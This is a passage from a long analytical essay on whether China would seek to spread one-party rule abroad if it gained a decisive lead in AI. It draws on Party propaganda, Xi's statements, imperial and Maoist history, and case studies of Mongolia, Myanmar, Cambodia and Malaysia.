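The strongest defence of the study is that the Party also teaches its peaceful statements in Chinese schools. If it only wanted to fool foreigners, it could have left those statements to diplomats. Pekingnology argues that a story told to 1.4 billion people, including the Party's 100 million members, becomes "a constraint as well as a message", because visibly contradicting it would hurt leaders politically.

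For this to work, Chinese citizens would have to notice that their government had broken its word, object to it, and have some way to make their leaders pay. Each step is doubtful. The Party controls the press and the schools, so it can reinterpret an old promise almost as easily as it spread it. For more than three decades it covered the country in slogans telling couples to have one child. It allowed two from 2016 and three from 2021, and soon officials were urging couples to have more. The old slogans did not stop it. (The comparison is imperfect because many couples were glad of the change, while a costly foreign venture might be less welcome.)

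The promise is also vague. Chinese schoolchildren may learn that China will never seek hegemony, but that lesson probably doesn't rule out sending police advisers to a friendly president or paying a foreign newspaper to drop a story. If Beijing did these things, it would describe them as cooperation or as resistance to American interference.

The Party has also prepared its citizens for that explanation. Carothers and Freedman hand-coded 1,761 People's Daily editorials about the United States from 2003 to 2022 and found a sustained rise in critical portrayals. The Wilson Center's later *Understanding the Chinese Government's Growing Use of Anti-American Propaganda* covers 1,776 editorials from 2004 to 2023 and identifies three narratives, all of which have become more aggressive since around 2018. One is that America is a dangerous hegemon that seeks to harm China and other countries. The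 two studies share an author and cover mostly the same years, so together they count as one good piece of evidence. In a policy paper on the later study, Carothers (2024) adds that this propaganda serves domestic purposes as well as reflecting worse relations, but warns Americans not to dismiss it as empty words.

The Party can tell foreigners and Chinese readers very different things. The Jamestown Foundation's *Party Messaging Belies International Outreach* examined almost 40 People's Daily articles from two weeks in January about the United States, its allies and other Western democracies. While Chinese leaders were talking to several of these countries about partnership, the newspaper attacked America's activities overseas, the EU's economic policies and Japan's imperial past. If what the Party teaches at home reveals its intentions, these articles have to count as evidence too.

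Pekingnology accepts this, and argues that analysts should treat friendly and hostile statements alike as data. It suggests separating the subjects on which Beijing promises peace from the narrow set on which it is willing to coerce. On that view, analysts should watch whether growing power widens that set or only leads Beijing to enforce the same claims more harshly. This is a sensible way to read the record, and it doesn't depend on the weaker claim that propaganda constrains the Party.

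Domestic messages probably do bind the Party in one direction. It has told several generations that Taiwan belongs to China, so a leader who let the island go would look like a traitor. Nationalists seem much less likely to turn on a leader because China had become too influential in Africa. Promises of firmness are therefore more binding than promises of restraint, which is roughly the opposite of what the defence needs.

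What the Party tells its citizens can still be modest evidence of its plans. A government that expected to commit soldiers and money to a global mission would probably start preparing the public for it. According to the University of Kansas' *Official newspaper of China has reduced foreign news coverage*, the People's Daily has cut its foreign coverage under Xi, which would be a strange choice if the Party were planning such a mission. However, the cut also creates a problem for Kang and colleagues' counts, because when a newspaper prints less foreign news, any word in it, including "struggle", will refer more often to domestic affairs. A decisive AI lead could also let China gain influence abroad with so few soldiers and so little money that the public would not need much preparation.

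In September 2025, China's international state broadcaster publicised the study and its conclusion that China is not pursuing global hegemony (CGTN, 2025). This doesn't discredit the study, but it shows that Beijing wants foreigners to believe the peaceful account. The fact that Chinese children also hear that account therefore doesn't rule out an attempt to reassure both audiences.

### A "new option" and a promise not to export it

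Two statements Xi made within seven weeks in 2017 show how much interpretation depends on the reader. In his October report to the Party congress, he said that Chinese socialism offered "a new option" for countries that want to develop faster while preserving their independence. On 1 December, he told representatives of political parties from around the world in Beijing that China would not "export" its model or ask other countries to copy it.

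Those who see limited aims find the two statements easy to reconcile, because other countries can decline an option. In their reading, Xi was boasting to his own party in October that China had grown rich without becoming a liberal democracy, and in December he ruled out the interpretation that worried foreigners. In an internal speech in 2023, he again expressed pride in the model and said China would not export it, which suggests that the December promise was more than a courtesy to his guests.

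Those who see expansive aims give the congress report more weight than the December speech, because the report guides the work of the whole Party while the speech was meant to reassure visitors. The Asan Forum stresses that Xi introduced his "new era" in the same report by saying the Party had made China a leading economic, technological and military power. On this reading, he offered the option then because China had become strong enough to do so. *Xi’s Vision for Transforming Global Governance* (2018) goes further and treats his speeches as a plan to restructure politics, security, development, culture and the environment worldwide. If the plan succeeded, partnerships centred on China would replace America's alliances.

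Xi's December promise is also compatible with Elizabeth Economy's point that Beijing exports elements of its system. A government that sells camera networks, trains foreign officials in managing the press and pays for party schools can truthfully say that it has not exported "the Chinese model", since no country has received the whole of it.

The October statement deserves somewhat more weight than the December one because it was a change. Chinese leaders since Deng had mostly avoided holding up their system as an example to others, but they had already said they would not export it. The October statement suggests that China is more likely to advertise its system than it seemed before. But it is poor evidence of active promotion as defined here, because Xi neither said that other countries should adopt one-party rule nor offered them anything for doing so. The December promise is weak evidence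 against imposition, and it doesn't address whether China would provide teaching and tools to governments that want them.

Different statements from Xi would have been more useful to a forecaster. If he had told the congress that developing countries needed a ruling party like China's, the case that China intends to actively promote its system would be much stronger. If he had told his foreign guests in December that China would refuse to train officials in censorship even when their governments asked, the promise would have been much more credible, because he would have been giving up something useful.

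### What the 2025 white paper puts first

In May 2025 the Chinese government published its first white paper devoted to national security. It names the people's security as the purpose of national security, but treats political security, its term for regime security, as fundamental. It also gives weight to territory, the economy and technology, but presents the Party's hold on power as the condition for the rest.

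This ranking was not new. Kang and colleagues trace China's official definition of its core interests to a white paper from September 2011, before Xi took power. Those interests included political stability, sovereignty, the primacy of the Party and economic development. The similarity between the two documents supports Kang and colleagues' claim that China's aims are enduring, at least over 14 years and a change of leader.

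The white paper is much weaker evidence that China's aims are limited than that the Party puts itself first, because Beckley and Brands argue from that same priority that China's aims are expansive. A reader who already accepts that the Party puts itself first should hardly change their forecast after reading the white paper.

The ranking makes it less likely that China would export its political system for the system's own sake. A government with that goal would promote its system wherever people were receptive, whereas one that puts its own survival first should concentrate on places that could threaten it.

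Official texts also describe what leaders want with the power they have now. Legro (2007), in *What China Will Want*, warned against extrapolating a rising power's intentions in a straight line. Kuo's *What Does China Want?* (2025) quotes Da Wei, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, on the gap in global leadership left by President Trump. Da Wei said he didn't think China had a strong appetite to fill it, or the capability. A decisive AI lead would give China the capability, and leaders who had never expected to have it might develop a stronger appetite for the role.

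## Checking whether China's aims grew with its power

A decisive AI lead would quickly make China much more powerful, so it helps to look at how Chinese rulers' aims changed when their power rose or fell in the past. If their aims usually grew with their power, the modest aims in today's official texts are a poor guide to what China would do with such a lead. If their aims changed for other reasons, such as ideology or fear of a rival, the forecast depends on how AI would affect those factors.

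### Emperors and their neighbours

For long periods before the nineteenth century, China had no equal in East Asia. David Kang, one of the three scholars who counted the Party's words, has long argued that its neighbours were fairly comfortable with this. Under the tributary order, Korea, Vietnam and other kingdoms sent missions with gifts to the emperor and accepted titles from him. In return they got trade, recognition of their kings and a good deal of independence. Kang counts only two large wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan between 1368 and 1841. In one of them, in the 1590s, China defended Korea against a Japanese invasion.

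This is the closest historical case to a Chinese hegemon without a regional rival, and it looks a lot like regional focus. Korea did adopt Confucian government and an examination system for officials, but mostly because its own rulers wanted them.

The other war is harder to reconcile with Kang's case. In 1406 the Yongle emperor of the Ming dynasty invaded Vietnam, saying he wanted to restore a royal family that a usurper had overthrown. He annexed the country the next year. Chinese officials ran it as a province, opened Confucian schools, ordered people to wear Chinese dress and destroyed Vietnamese books. China was fully imposing its system on Vietnam, and it stopped in 1427 only because a long rebellion had made the occupation too expensive.

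The Ming remained much stronger than Vietnam for generations but did not try again to impose their rule there, so having the power to do it did not lead them to do it repeatedly. That restraint may not carry over to a China with dominant AI, because the Ming stopped on account of a rebellion, and surveillance AI and autonomous weapons could make such a rebellion much easier to put down.

Kang's count also leaves out Inner Asia. Between the 1690s and the 1750s the Qing dynasty took control of Mongolia, Tibet and what is now Xinjiang, and its armies killed or scattered most of the Dzungars, a Mongol people who had resisted them. Kang's defenders can rightly reply that the steppe peoples threatened China in a way that Korea did not, but this means that China's restraint depended on whom the court saw as a threat. The Qing also treated conquering these lands and giving them China's political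 system as separate decisions. They governed mostly through Mongol princes, Tibetan clergy and local Muslim officials, and Xinjiang became an ordinary province only in 1884.

The tributary order is a weak guide to whether a dominant China under the Party would tolerate a rival idea of government. The neighbours the emperors left alone were monarchies too, so they did not have to worry that their subjects would hear about elections in a country such as Korea.

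### Revolution from a poor country

Mao Zedong, who led China from 1949 to 1976, tried much harder than any emperor to spread a political programme. According to the Asian Review of Books' review of Julia Lovell's history *Maoism*, the Party spent hundreds of millions of dollars on this effort and gave away training and weapons while millions of Chinese people starved. The South China Morning Post's review of the same book mentions uprisings as far apart as India and Peru.

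China gave some of its most direct help to communists near its borders. The CIA's *Peking's Support of Insurgencies in Southeast Asia* (1973) describes senior Chinese officers holding command posts in the headquarters of Burmese and Thai insurgents, while more junior officers fought in the ranks. Chinese army units in neighbouring Yunnan province trained and supplied the rebels.

China gave Malaya's communists shelter, advice and a radio station. Their leader, Chin Peng, had fled to Beijing after losing a war against British and Malayan forces. Choo (2022) recounts in *Red Terror* that Chinese leaders predicted a wave of revolutions across Southeast Asia and urged the Malayan party to take up arms again. The party did so in 1968, killing 17 Malaysian security personnel in an ambush. From November 1969 it also broadcast to Malaysia and Singapore from southern China, using Chinese equipment.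 The director of its Chinese-language programmes later compared the broadcasts to leftover rice and recalled that even communists in the field were reluctant to listen.

Beijing had little control over what its money and weapons achieved. Moscow had used an organisation called the Comintern to keep foreign communists in line, but New Statesman's *The big reach of the little red book* (2019) points out that there was no "Maointern" and that Beijing handed out funds casually. Local movements often put their own concerns first. Most of what Beijing did was active promotion, though sending officers to command rebels against a neighbouring government comes close to attempted imposition.

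China exported revolution while it was poor, so capability can't explain why it did. The Singaporean diplomat Tommy Koh writes in *Deng Xiaoping and Singapore* that China accounted for only 2 per cent of the world economy in 1978, two years after Mao's death, and that the average Singaporean earned almost ten times as much as the average Chinese.

American intelligence analysts disagreed about why Mao's China backed insurgents in Southeast Asia. The CIA's *China and Southeast Asia* (1971) presented the insurgents mainly as a source of leverage. Beijing supported them in unfriendly countries and cut back its open help where relations were good. On this view, its constant aim was regional security, through a belt of neutral or communist states that would accept Chinese influence and keep out Western and Soviet pressure.

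Burma is a good test of that explanation. Its leader, Ne Win, had a very friendly visit to Beijing in August 1971, and relations between the two countries seemed repaired. If Beijing had been aiding the Burmese rebels to gain leverage, the aid should then have fallen. But in April 1973 the CIA reported that covert aid to Burmese and Thai insurgents had expanded significantly, even though the rebels were unlikely to threaten either government and the aid was damaging China's diplomacy. The CIA analyst considered several motives, including bureaucratic disarray and competition with Moscow, and concluded that China supported the insurgents largely "because that's the way the boss, Mao Tse-tung, wants it". He was guessing at Mao's reasons from outside. But Beijing was giving up better relations with its neighbours, which it wanted, and that is stronger evidence of ideology than the amount of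 aid.

Rivalry with Moscow also gave Beijing a reason to fund foreign communists, because the two were competing for their loyalty. China and the Soviet Union had been allies in the 1950s, then fell out over ideology and the leadership of world communism. *The Chinese communist revolution, Maoism and its global influence* cites the historian Arif Dirlik's view that this split, together with Mao's Cultural Revolution from 1966, put China at the centre of world radicalism.

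By the mid-1970s, the same rivalry gave Beijing a reason to stop, because it now feared Soviet power in Asia and wanted help from the governments its guerrillas were trying to overthrow. The CIA's *Peking's 'Dual-Track' Policy in Southeast Asia Produces Gains* (1975) describes how China even promoted a continued American military presence as a barrier to the Soviet Union. China opened relations with Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand in 1974 and 1975, but three radio stations on its soil kept calling for armed struggle in the region. In 1970 the Chinese Communist Party had sent Malaya's communists its "warmest fraternal greetings" and spoken of a duty to support them. In 1975 the greetings were only "warm", and the Party no longer mentioned the duty.

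In November 1978 Deng Xiaoping visited Singapore to seek support against Vietnam and the Soviet Union. As Koh recounts, Prime Minister Lee Kuan Yew told him that Singapore's neighbours wanted to isolate the "Chinese dragon" instead of the "Russian bear". They feared China because it backed insurgents, appealed to ethnic Chinese abroad and broadcast attacks on their governments. According to South China Morning Post's *Friendly panda, fiery dragon*, Lee advised Deng to stop the broadcasts, and Deng listened. The Malayan station closed in June 1981 on the Party's orders.

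Lee's request was probably not the only cause. The station aimed at Thailand had already closed in 1979, when Beijing needed Thai help to arm the Khmer Rouge, the Cambodian communists fighting a Vietnamese occupation. The change lasted, although some observers had doubted it and The Christian Science Monitor's *China's insurgency letup* had asked whether it was a ploy. Malaya's communists moved their broadcasts to the Thai border and made peace in 1989.

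China thus stopped exporting revolution just as its fastest growth was beginning. Its efforts to spread revolution had followed ideology and the rivalry with Moscow more closely than its power. Growth also gave Beijing a new reason for restraint, because it needed trade and calm neighbours. A decisive AI lead might weaken that reason. But as Rolland noted, the Party no longer has a revolutionary creed to spread, and Paul (2021) writes in *What Biden's Top China Theorist Gets Wrong* that Xi's official ideology has little of Maoism's appeal.

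Mao's record also shows that one leader's convictions can override China's interests for years. Nobody knows who would run the Party if it gained a decisive lead in AI, or what that person would believe.

### Three changes of strategy since 1989

In *The long game* (2021), Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, makes one of the most detailed cases that China's ambitions have grown since the Cold War. He argues that Beijing has been trying to displace American power, at first in Asia and now worldwide.

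Doshi built a database of Party documents, including officials' memoirs, biographies and daily records, some of them from bookshops in Hong Kong and Taiwan. He looks for formal guidelines that represent agreement within the Party and traces how they change. He also asks whether the Party's institutions could coordinate a strategy, and whether China's military, economic and diplomatic conduct changed along with its words. Intentions are hard to assess, as Mastro (2022) observes in a review, and using all three kinds of evidence makes Doshi's case harder to dismiss than one that relies on speeches alone.

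In his account, Beijing changes strategy when it sharply revises its view of how powerful or threatening the United States is.

| Period | What changed Beijing's view of America | Strategy | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989–2008 | Tiananmen, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse made the United States look much more threatening | "Blunting": quietly weakening American power over China, especially in Asia | Buying mines, submarines and anti-ship missiles; joining regional bodies in order to stall them |
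| 2008–2016 | The financial crisis made the United States look weaker | "Building": laying the foundations of regional hegemony | Buying aircraft carriers; founding the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank; the Belt and Road Initiative |
| Since 2016 | Brexit, Donald Trump's election and the West's early response to the pandemic made the West look as if it was retreating | "Expansion": blunting and building worldwide | Seeking bases around the world, leadership in international institutions and dominance in technologies such as AI |

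The naval evidence is the most persuasive. Aircraft carriers are useful for controlling distant waters but vulnerable to a stronger navy. According to Doshi, China delayed buying them while its main concern was keeping American ships away, then invested in them after 2008. Its growing budget must explain some of this, but China changed the types of weapon it bought as well as the number. The change began under Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, who revised Deng's advice to bide time and told officials to "actively accomplish something". That makes it harder to attribute China's wider ambitions to Xi alone.

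A decisive Chinese lead in AI would lower Beijing's estimate of American power much more than the financial crisis did, so Doshi's theory predicts that China's ambitions would expand again. But the theory mostly explains how a rising state displaces a stronger one, and is less useful for predicting what that state does once it has succeeded.

He does describe what a Chinese order might look like. In Asia, American forces would leave Japan and Korea, Taiwan would unify with China, and neighbours would defer to Beijing. Elsewhere, China would promote autocratic norms and have "partial hegemony" in much of the developing world. He expects this order to benefit well-connected elites at the expense of voters, which sounds more like support on request than like a plan to create one-party states. (He cites Rolland for the idea of partial hegemony, so his book and her study don't count as two independent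 findings on that point.)

Paul accepts most of what Doshi writes about Asia but finds his evidence of China's global ambitions thin. Doshi quotes Xi's remarks about China approaching the centre of the world stage, and Chinese scholars who write about surpassing the United States. Paul replies that a country can want all this without wanting to be the only superpower. He also thinks that any rising China, even a democratic one, would have become more ambitious. That weakens Doshi's claim that China's perceptions of America drive its strategy. But if rising powers generally want more, a China with dominant AI would too, so Paul's argument doesn't make that prospect look any safer.

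Kang and colleagues make the more basic objection that China's aims haven't grown at all. Doshi continued the debate in his 2026 letter to International Security.

Another problem is that Doshi chose his shocks knowing what China did next, and some events that should have mattered don't start a new phase in his account. The United States must have looked more threatening to China after sending two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan in 1996, and again after bombing China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Doshi could reasonably answer that China was already blunting American power and had no need to change course, but a theory that can accommodate such events so easily is hard to prove wrong.

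### Bases and the four Global Initiatives

China opened its first overseas military base, in Djibouti, in 2017, and a joint centre with Cambodia at the Ream naval base in 2025. The United States has hundreds of military sites abroad. Djibouti lies on the shipping route between Asia and Europe, so a base there could be an early step towards global military power or a way to protect China's existing trade.

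China's weapons still suggest a focus on Asia. *Pole Positioning* (Carr and Köhler, 2025) reports that China's launchers for medium- and intermediate-range ballistic missiles rose from 46 to 352 between 1999 and 2024. Those missiles are much more useful in a war over Taiwan than in controlling a government in Africa. But China also nearly doubled its large surface warships, from 53 to 102, and these can operate farther from China.

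Xi's four Global Initiatives are a clearer sign of wider ambitions, because they propose principles for every country. He announced the Global Development Initiative in 2021, the Global Security Initiative in 2022, the Global Civilization Initiative in 2023 and the Global Governance Initiative in 2025. The development text puts economic growth first. The security and governance texts both call for respect for each country's choice of social system. The civilization text, the most direct of the four, calls on countries not to impose their own values or models on others.

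These principles are less neutral than they sound. Carr and Köhler write that Beijing's "right to development" puts economic progress for the many above individual political and civil rights, and that its idea of sovereignty rules out interference over values or governance. If every country accepted these principles, a dictator who jailed his opponents would face much less foreign criticism. Democracies could keep their elections but would have to stop pressing other countries to hold them. This is close to Weiss's idea of a world safe for autocracies, and no country would have to copy China to bring it about.

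The promise not to impose a system is also much older than the Initiatives. In May 1974 Premier Zhou Enlai told Malaysia's visiting prime minister that a country's people choose its social system and that other countries cannot impose one. Seven weeks earlier, Deng had told the United Nations that the world should oppose China if it ever became a bullying superpower. *A Thorough Explanation of China's Long-Term Strategy* (2021), Mattis's review of Doshi's book, opens with that passage. Yet in 1974 a radio station on Chinese soil was also urging Malaysians to overthrow their government, so the promise alone is almost worthless as evidence.

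In the same speech, Zhou called support for the struggles of oppressed peoples China's "internationalist duty". The four Initiatives include no such duty. The Party was fairly open about exporting revolution when it was doing so, so this omission is better evidence of a change than another promise of non-interference. But it is weak evidence of whether China would give support on request, and the Security Initiative comes with offers to train foreign police, which a later section covers.

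### Wider aims and bigger risks

China's aims have shifted perhaps half a dozen times, and the shifts don't follow a simple pattern. The Ming invaded Vietnam when China was strong, and Mao exported revolution when it was weak. Deng stopped exporting revolution as China began to grow, and Beijing's ambitions widened again after 2008.

Only two of the changes Doshi describes, in 2008 and 2016, show China's aims expanding after America looked weaker. If China's aims had a 50 per cent chance of widening at each point for unrelated reasons, the chance of their widening both times would be 25 per cent. The true chance at each point was probably higher, because China was getting richer and acquiring more interests abroad to protect. At 70 per cent, the chance of both would be about half (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Doshi's texts add some evidence of a link, since they show Party leaders tying strategy to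 American power, but two cases are very little support for a forecast about a much larger shock.

The evidence that China takes bigger risks for old aims is much stronger. Its claims in the South China Sea predate communist rule, but the South China Morning Post observes that its posture has changed dramatically since 1978. At a regional meeting in 2010, Foreign Minister Yang Jiechi said that "China is a big country and other countries are small countries". In June 2024 the Chinese coast guard rammed a Philippine boat and injured several sailors. With a decisive AI lead, China would probably keep taking bigger risks, because it would have less to fear from retaliation.

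China now wants more influence over global rules, and probably more military reach, than it did under Deng. But it hasn't resumed anything like Mao's campaign to change how other countries are governed, even though its share of the world economy rose from 2 per cent in 1978 to 15 per cent by 2018, on Koh's figures. This is decent evidence that economic growth alone doesn't revive that campaign, but weaker evidence about what China would do with dominant AI, because the United States was stronger than China throughout those years.

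On this history alone, Taiwan and the Philippines would have far more reason than Peru to worry about a decisive Chinese lead in AI. Peru could expect more Chinese pressure over trade, votes at the United Nations and access to its ports. This history gives little reason to think Beijing would also want Peru to become a one-party state, unless the Party again had a leader who cared as much as Mao did about spreading its system.

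## Examining countries where Beijing already has strong leverage

If China wanted to convert other countries to its political system, the easiest places to start would be small or poor ones that rely on it for trade, loans or weapons. Mongolia, for example, would find a dispute with Beijing much harder to withstand than Germany would. China's treatment of dependent democracies is therefore better evidence of its aims than its treatment of strong ones.

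The main weakness of this test is that Beijing may be holding back because the United States is watching. Bringing down an elected government in Mongolia would win China one obedient neighbour, but it might push Japan, India and Vietnam closer to Washington.

A useful test case also has to be a democracy when China gains leverage over it. Laos became a one-party state in 1975, long before China became its main creditor, so its politics can't show whether Beijing converts other countries to its system. Few countries combine competitive elections with heavy dependence on China.

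### Mongolia

China took 89.4 per cent of Mongolia's exports in 2025 and supplied 40.9 per cent of its imports, according to Trading Economics' *Mongolia Trade Surplus Hits 10-Year High*. Mongolia's only neighbours are China and Russia, so the United States could do little to help if Beijing closed the border. Even so, Mongolia has held multiparty elections since its peaceful revolution in 1990. *Mongolia* (2026), from the American organisation Freedom House, scores the country 84 out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties and rates it Free.

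Mongolia's politics are turbulent. In March 2026 parliament confirmed the third prime minister in nine months, after a boycott by the opposition and part of the ruling party, according to The Straits Times' *Mongolia names new prime minister following stalemate in Parliament*. In November President Khurelsukh Ukhnaa resigned after a politician from a rival faction of his party accused him of profiting from a railway project. ABC News' *Mongolia's lawmakers accept president's resignation following corruption accusations* (2026) reports that the law requires an election within four months, and that experts see a power play within the ruling party.

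Beijing has kept doing business with Mongolia throughout. When Foreign Minister Wang Yi visited in 2026, Khurelsukh told him that trade with China should reach $20 billion that year, according to StratNews Global's *Mongolia Eyes $20 Billion Trade Target With China*. Xinhua, China's state news agency, covered the coming vote in a few neutral sentences in *Mongolia to set date for snap presidential election before Dec. 20* (2026).

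Mongolia is a good example of China using its leverage to protect its regime abroad. After the Dalai Lama visited in November 2016, Beijing put new fees on goods crossing the border and suspended talks on a loan. Within weeks, Mongolia's foreign minister said the Dalai Lama would not be invited again. Beijing had forced an elected government to give way on Tibet without demanding any change in how it governed.

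Beijing has an unusually strong reason to worry about Mongolia's example as a democracy, because more ethnic Mongols live in China than in Mongolia. In 2020 thousands of Mongols in China protested when the authorities replaced Mongolian with Mandarin in some school lessons. Beckley and Brands could reply that Beijing is happy for them to see a democracy that had three prime ministers in nine months. That is plausible, but it narrows their argument. Many poor democracies are just as unstable, and if instability makes them harmless to the Party, Beijing has little reason to work against them.

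How much Mongolia should change a forecast depends on how much weight one gives to American deterrence. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a China with expansive aims would by now have visibly pressured Mongolia to restrict its elections, and a 5 per cent chance that a China with limited aims would have done so. The lack of visible pressure would then move an undecided reader from 50 to about 61 per cent for limited aims. But if fear of the American reaction would have cut the 40 per cent chance to 15, the reader should move only to about 53 per cent. Russia's presence makes the second calculation more plausible, because Russia supplies a quarter of Mongolia's imports and Beijing would not want to offend Moscow.

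### Myanmar

China accounts for nearly a third of Myanmar's trade, sells weapons to its army and depends on pipelines that carry oil and gas across Myanmar to Yunnan. It has worked with generals, an elected government and rebels in turn.

In 2007 China vetoed a UN resolution against human rights violations by Myanmar's military government. Bader (2016), in *China’s rise is not making the world more authoritarian*, attributes the veto to security concerns rather than affection for the generals. Beijing feared that their misrule would bring outside intervention and leave China encircled by the United States, and it hoped they would reform enough to calm their people.

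Aung San Suu Kyi's party won Myanmar's 2015 election, and Beijing adjusted easily. Relations were warmer than under the previous president, a former general who had suspended construction of a large Chinese-backed dam. Xi visited in January 2020 and signed a long list of agreements with her government, including one for a port on the Bay of Bengal.

Myanmar's army overthrew Aung San Suu Kyi in February 2021. The coup brought civil war to China's border, arson attacks on Chinese factories and a boom in online scam compounds that robbed Chinese citizens. Beijing's response suggests that it did not want autocracy in Myanmar for its own sake. In October 2023 an alliance of ethnic armed groups with ties to China attacked the army in the north-east, and many observers think Beijing allowed the attack because the junta had failed to shut the compounds. When the rebels gained more than Beijing wanted,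 it closed border crossings and pressed them to stop. One group returned the city of Lashio to the army in April 2025.

Beijing then backed the election that the junta began in December 2025. Suu Kyi's party could not take part, and the army's party won.

China has helped Myanmar's military government survive, but its choice of partners there has depended on who could protect its border and investments. A government with no preference between democracy and autocracy would behave this way, and so would one that preferred autocracies but cared more about security. Myanmar is therefore good evidence against the idea that Beijing puts ideology first, but it doesn't show that Beijing has no preference at all. APARC's *Southeast Asia* argues that Beijing does not determine the future of the region's undemocratic mainland, at least not yet.

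### Cambodia, Laos and a Malaysian counterexample

The Cambodian People's Party, led by Hun Sen, came close to losing the 2013 election, and large protests followed. In 2017 Cambodia's highest court dissolved the main opposition party, leaving the ruling party without a serious opponent in the 2018 election. Cambodia's score on the electoral democracy index from V-Dem, a research project, fell from 0.32 in 2013 to 0.20 in 2023 on a scale from 0 to 1.

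*Is Chinese Investment Driving Authoritarianism?* (Loughlin, 2025) shows how Chinese money steadied the party during this crisis. Annual Chinese investment rose from about $500 million in 2013 to about $800 million in 2018, when China was Cambodia's largest investor, trading partner and donor. Much of the money passed through businessmen who depended on Hun Sen. For example, a Chinese company owns 51 per cent of the Lower Sesan II hydroelectric dam, and the group of a Cambodian senator and tycoon owns 39 per cent. The tycoon's businesses also sponsor military units that suppress dissent. Elites who profited from Chinese investment had little reason to desert the government.

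The projects also let the party present critics as a threat to the country's development, and Chinese support made Western penalties less frightening. Loughlin cites internal party documents in which Cambodian officials already expected China's growing influence to help them resist American pressure. In August 2023, Hun Sen handed power to his son, Hun Manet, who has continued to act as an intermediary between Chinese and Cambodian businesses.

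All this is consistent with Beijing giving support when a government asks for it. Cambodia's ruling party came to power in 1979 through a Vietnamese invasion, and Beijing armed the party's enemies for the next decade. Hun Sen did not need China to teach him how to repress opponents, but he did need money and diplomatic cover, which Beijing later supplied.

Malaysia embraced the Belt and Road just as eagerly but became more democratic. Its ruling coalition lost the 2018 election after more than six decades in power. Loughlin argues that Chinese investment contributed to the defeat by increasing public anger about corruption while the elite was splitting. Malaysia's V-Dem score rose from 0.33 in 2017 to 0.47 in 2019.

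After Malaysian voters removed an incumbent friendly to Beijing, China accepted a lower price for a disputed railway in 2019 rather than punishing their choice, and later Malaysian governments kept seeking Chinese investment. This is good evidence that Beijing can tolerate a democratic change of government in a country where it has a lot of money at stake. Yen (2024) also emphasizes domestic politics, arguing in *Exporting Autocracy via BRI?* that Southeast Asian elites use the available money to strengthen their coalitions when their political survival is at risk.

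Laos depends on China even more than Cambodia does. It owes China around half of its foreign debt, much of it for power projects and a roughly $6 billion railway to the Chinese border. Beijing has let Laos postpone large repayments since 2020, and a Chinese state company has taken majority control of the country's high-voltage grid. The ruling party still allows no opposition. The postponements probably help it stay in power, since a default would hurt the whole country. But the party learned its methods largely from Vietnamese communists, and Beijing may have allowed the postponements simply to improve its chances of being repaid.

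### Whether ties to China keep autocrats in power

The cases of Cambodia and Malaysia suggest that Chinese money can either strengthen or weaken an autocrat. Statistical studies can test which effect is more common. Julia Bader, a political scientist at the University of Amsterdam, did much of the early work.

Julia Bader's *China, autocratic patron?* (2015) examines whether autocratic regimes' survival between 1993 and 2008 was related to their ties to China through state visits, arms trading, aid projects, economic cooperation and trade dependence. Only dependence on exports to China was associated with longer survival. Her 2016 summary adds that neither oil producers nor African countries alone explain the result, and that none of the ties helped democratic leaders stay in office.

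Of all these ties, exports to China are probably the one Beijing uses least as a political reward. Chinese factories buy copper because they need it, and the income would help a dictator pay his supporters whoever the buyer was. A government that wanted to favour fellow autocrats would use state visits, weapons and aid, and Bader found no significant effect from them. This is moderately good evidence that China did not run a successful campaign to keep autocrats in power during those years. It is weaker evidence about Beijing's intentions, because Beijing could have tried and failed.

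Bader's *Propping up dictators?* (2015), which covers 1998 to 2008, also found that Chinese economic cooperation was associated with the survival of autocracies built around a ruling party and the collapse of those without one. One possible reason is that a party can distribute the money in an orderly way, while a strongman's followers fight over it. Malaysia is a reason not to rely too heavily on this pattern, since its powerful ruling party lost power anyway.

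In *China Lending and the Political Economy of Leader Survival*, Shea, Reinsberg and Kern (2025) studied 115 developing countries from 2000 to 2015, a period that includes the first years of the Belt and Road. They found that Chinese loans helped leaders stay in office longer, especially in more corrupt regimes. Because Beijing may prefer to lend to leaders who already look secure, they used a shift-share instrument, which typically predicts each country's borrowing from changes in the lender's total supply and the country's earlier exposure to it. Neither should depend on how secure the current leader is.

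The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Bader's measures of aid and economic cooperation are not the same as loans, Chinese lending grew enormously after 2008, and a leader can last longer without the country becoming less democratic. A 2022 working paper by Gregory Caskey, summarised in SCCEI's *Political Effects of China’s International Lending on Recipient Countries*, finds that Chinese development lending makes democracies more democratic and autocracies more autocratic, with a stronger effect in autocracies. Lee, in *The Impact of Chinese Aid on Democratization*, likewise argues that the effect of Chinese aid in Southeast Asia depends on the recipient's political system. If these findings are right, Chinese money mostly strengthens the political system a country already has.

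China may not be special in this respect. *Ties to the Rest* finds that links among autocracies in general affect how long those regimes last, and its main example is Saudi Arabia's support for incumbents after the Arab Spring.

Bader's earlier doctoral thesis, *China, autocratic cooperation and autocratic survival*, makes a more worrying argument. It starts from the premise that an autocratic power should prefer other states to become autocratic too. An autocrat answers to a few powerful people, so a foreign government can win his cooperation by offering less than it would have to offer a leader who must satisfy millions of voters. Comparing Myanmar, Cambodia and Mongolia, Bader found that the more autocratic governments complied more with Beijing's interests.

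This would give China a reason to promote autocracy even if it had no ideological motive. But that reason would weaken as China's power grew. If a decisive AI lead made democracies as compliant as Cambodia, Beijing would gain less from changing how they were governed.

### Vietnam and ideological affinity

Vietnam's political system is the closest to China's in Southeast Asia, and China accounts for about a quarter of Vietnam's trade. But the two countries fought a war in 1979, and in 2014 Chinese and Vietnamese ships rammed each other for weeks after China moved an oil rig into waters that Vietnam claims.

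In 2021, Pepinsky, of Cornell University, used Vietnam to argue that Chinese foreign policy is not ideological. In an interview with The China Project about an essay he had written with Weiss, he said he would change his mind if China favoured countries with similar political systems and found it easier to form alliances with them. He would expect this pattern if China were spreading authoritarianism, but he and Weiss did not find it in the region.

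Pepinsky said that competition for influence shaped China's relations with Vietnam more than their common communist origins did. Rodrigo Duterte, then president of the Philippines, was much friendlier to Beijing without sharing its ideology. Pepinsky explained Cambodia's closeness to China by old rivalries with Vietnam, which the Sino-Soviet split had reinforced. He thought Singapore was the only country in the region where a claim of political affinity with China was even plausible.

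Later events tested his argument again. Ferdinand Marcos Jr. replaced Duterte in 2022 and gave American forces access to more Philippine bases, and relations with China deteriorated badly. The Philippines was a democracy under both presidents, so its political system can't explain the change.

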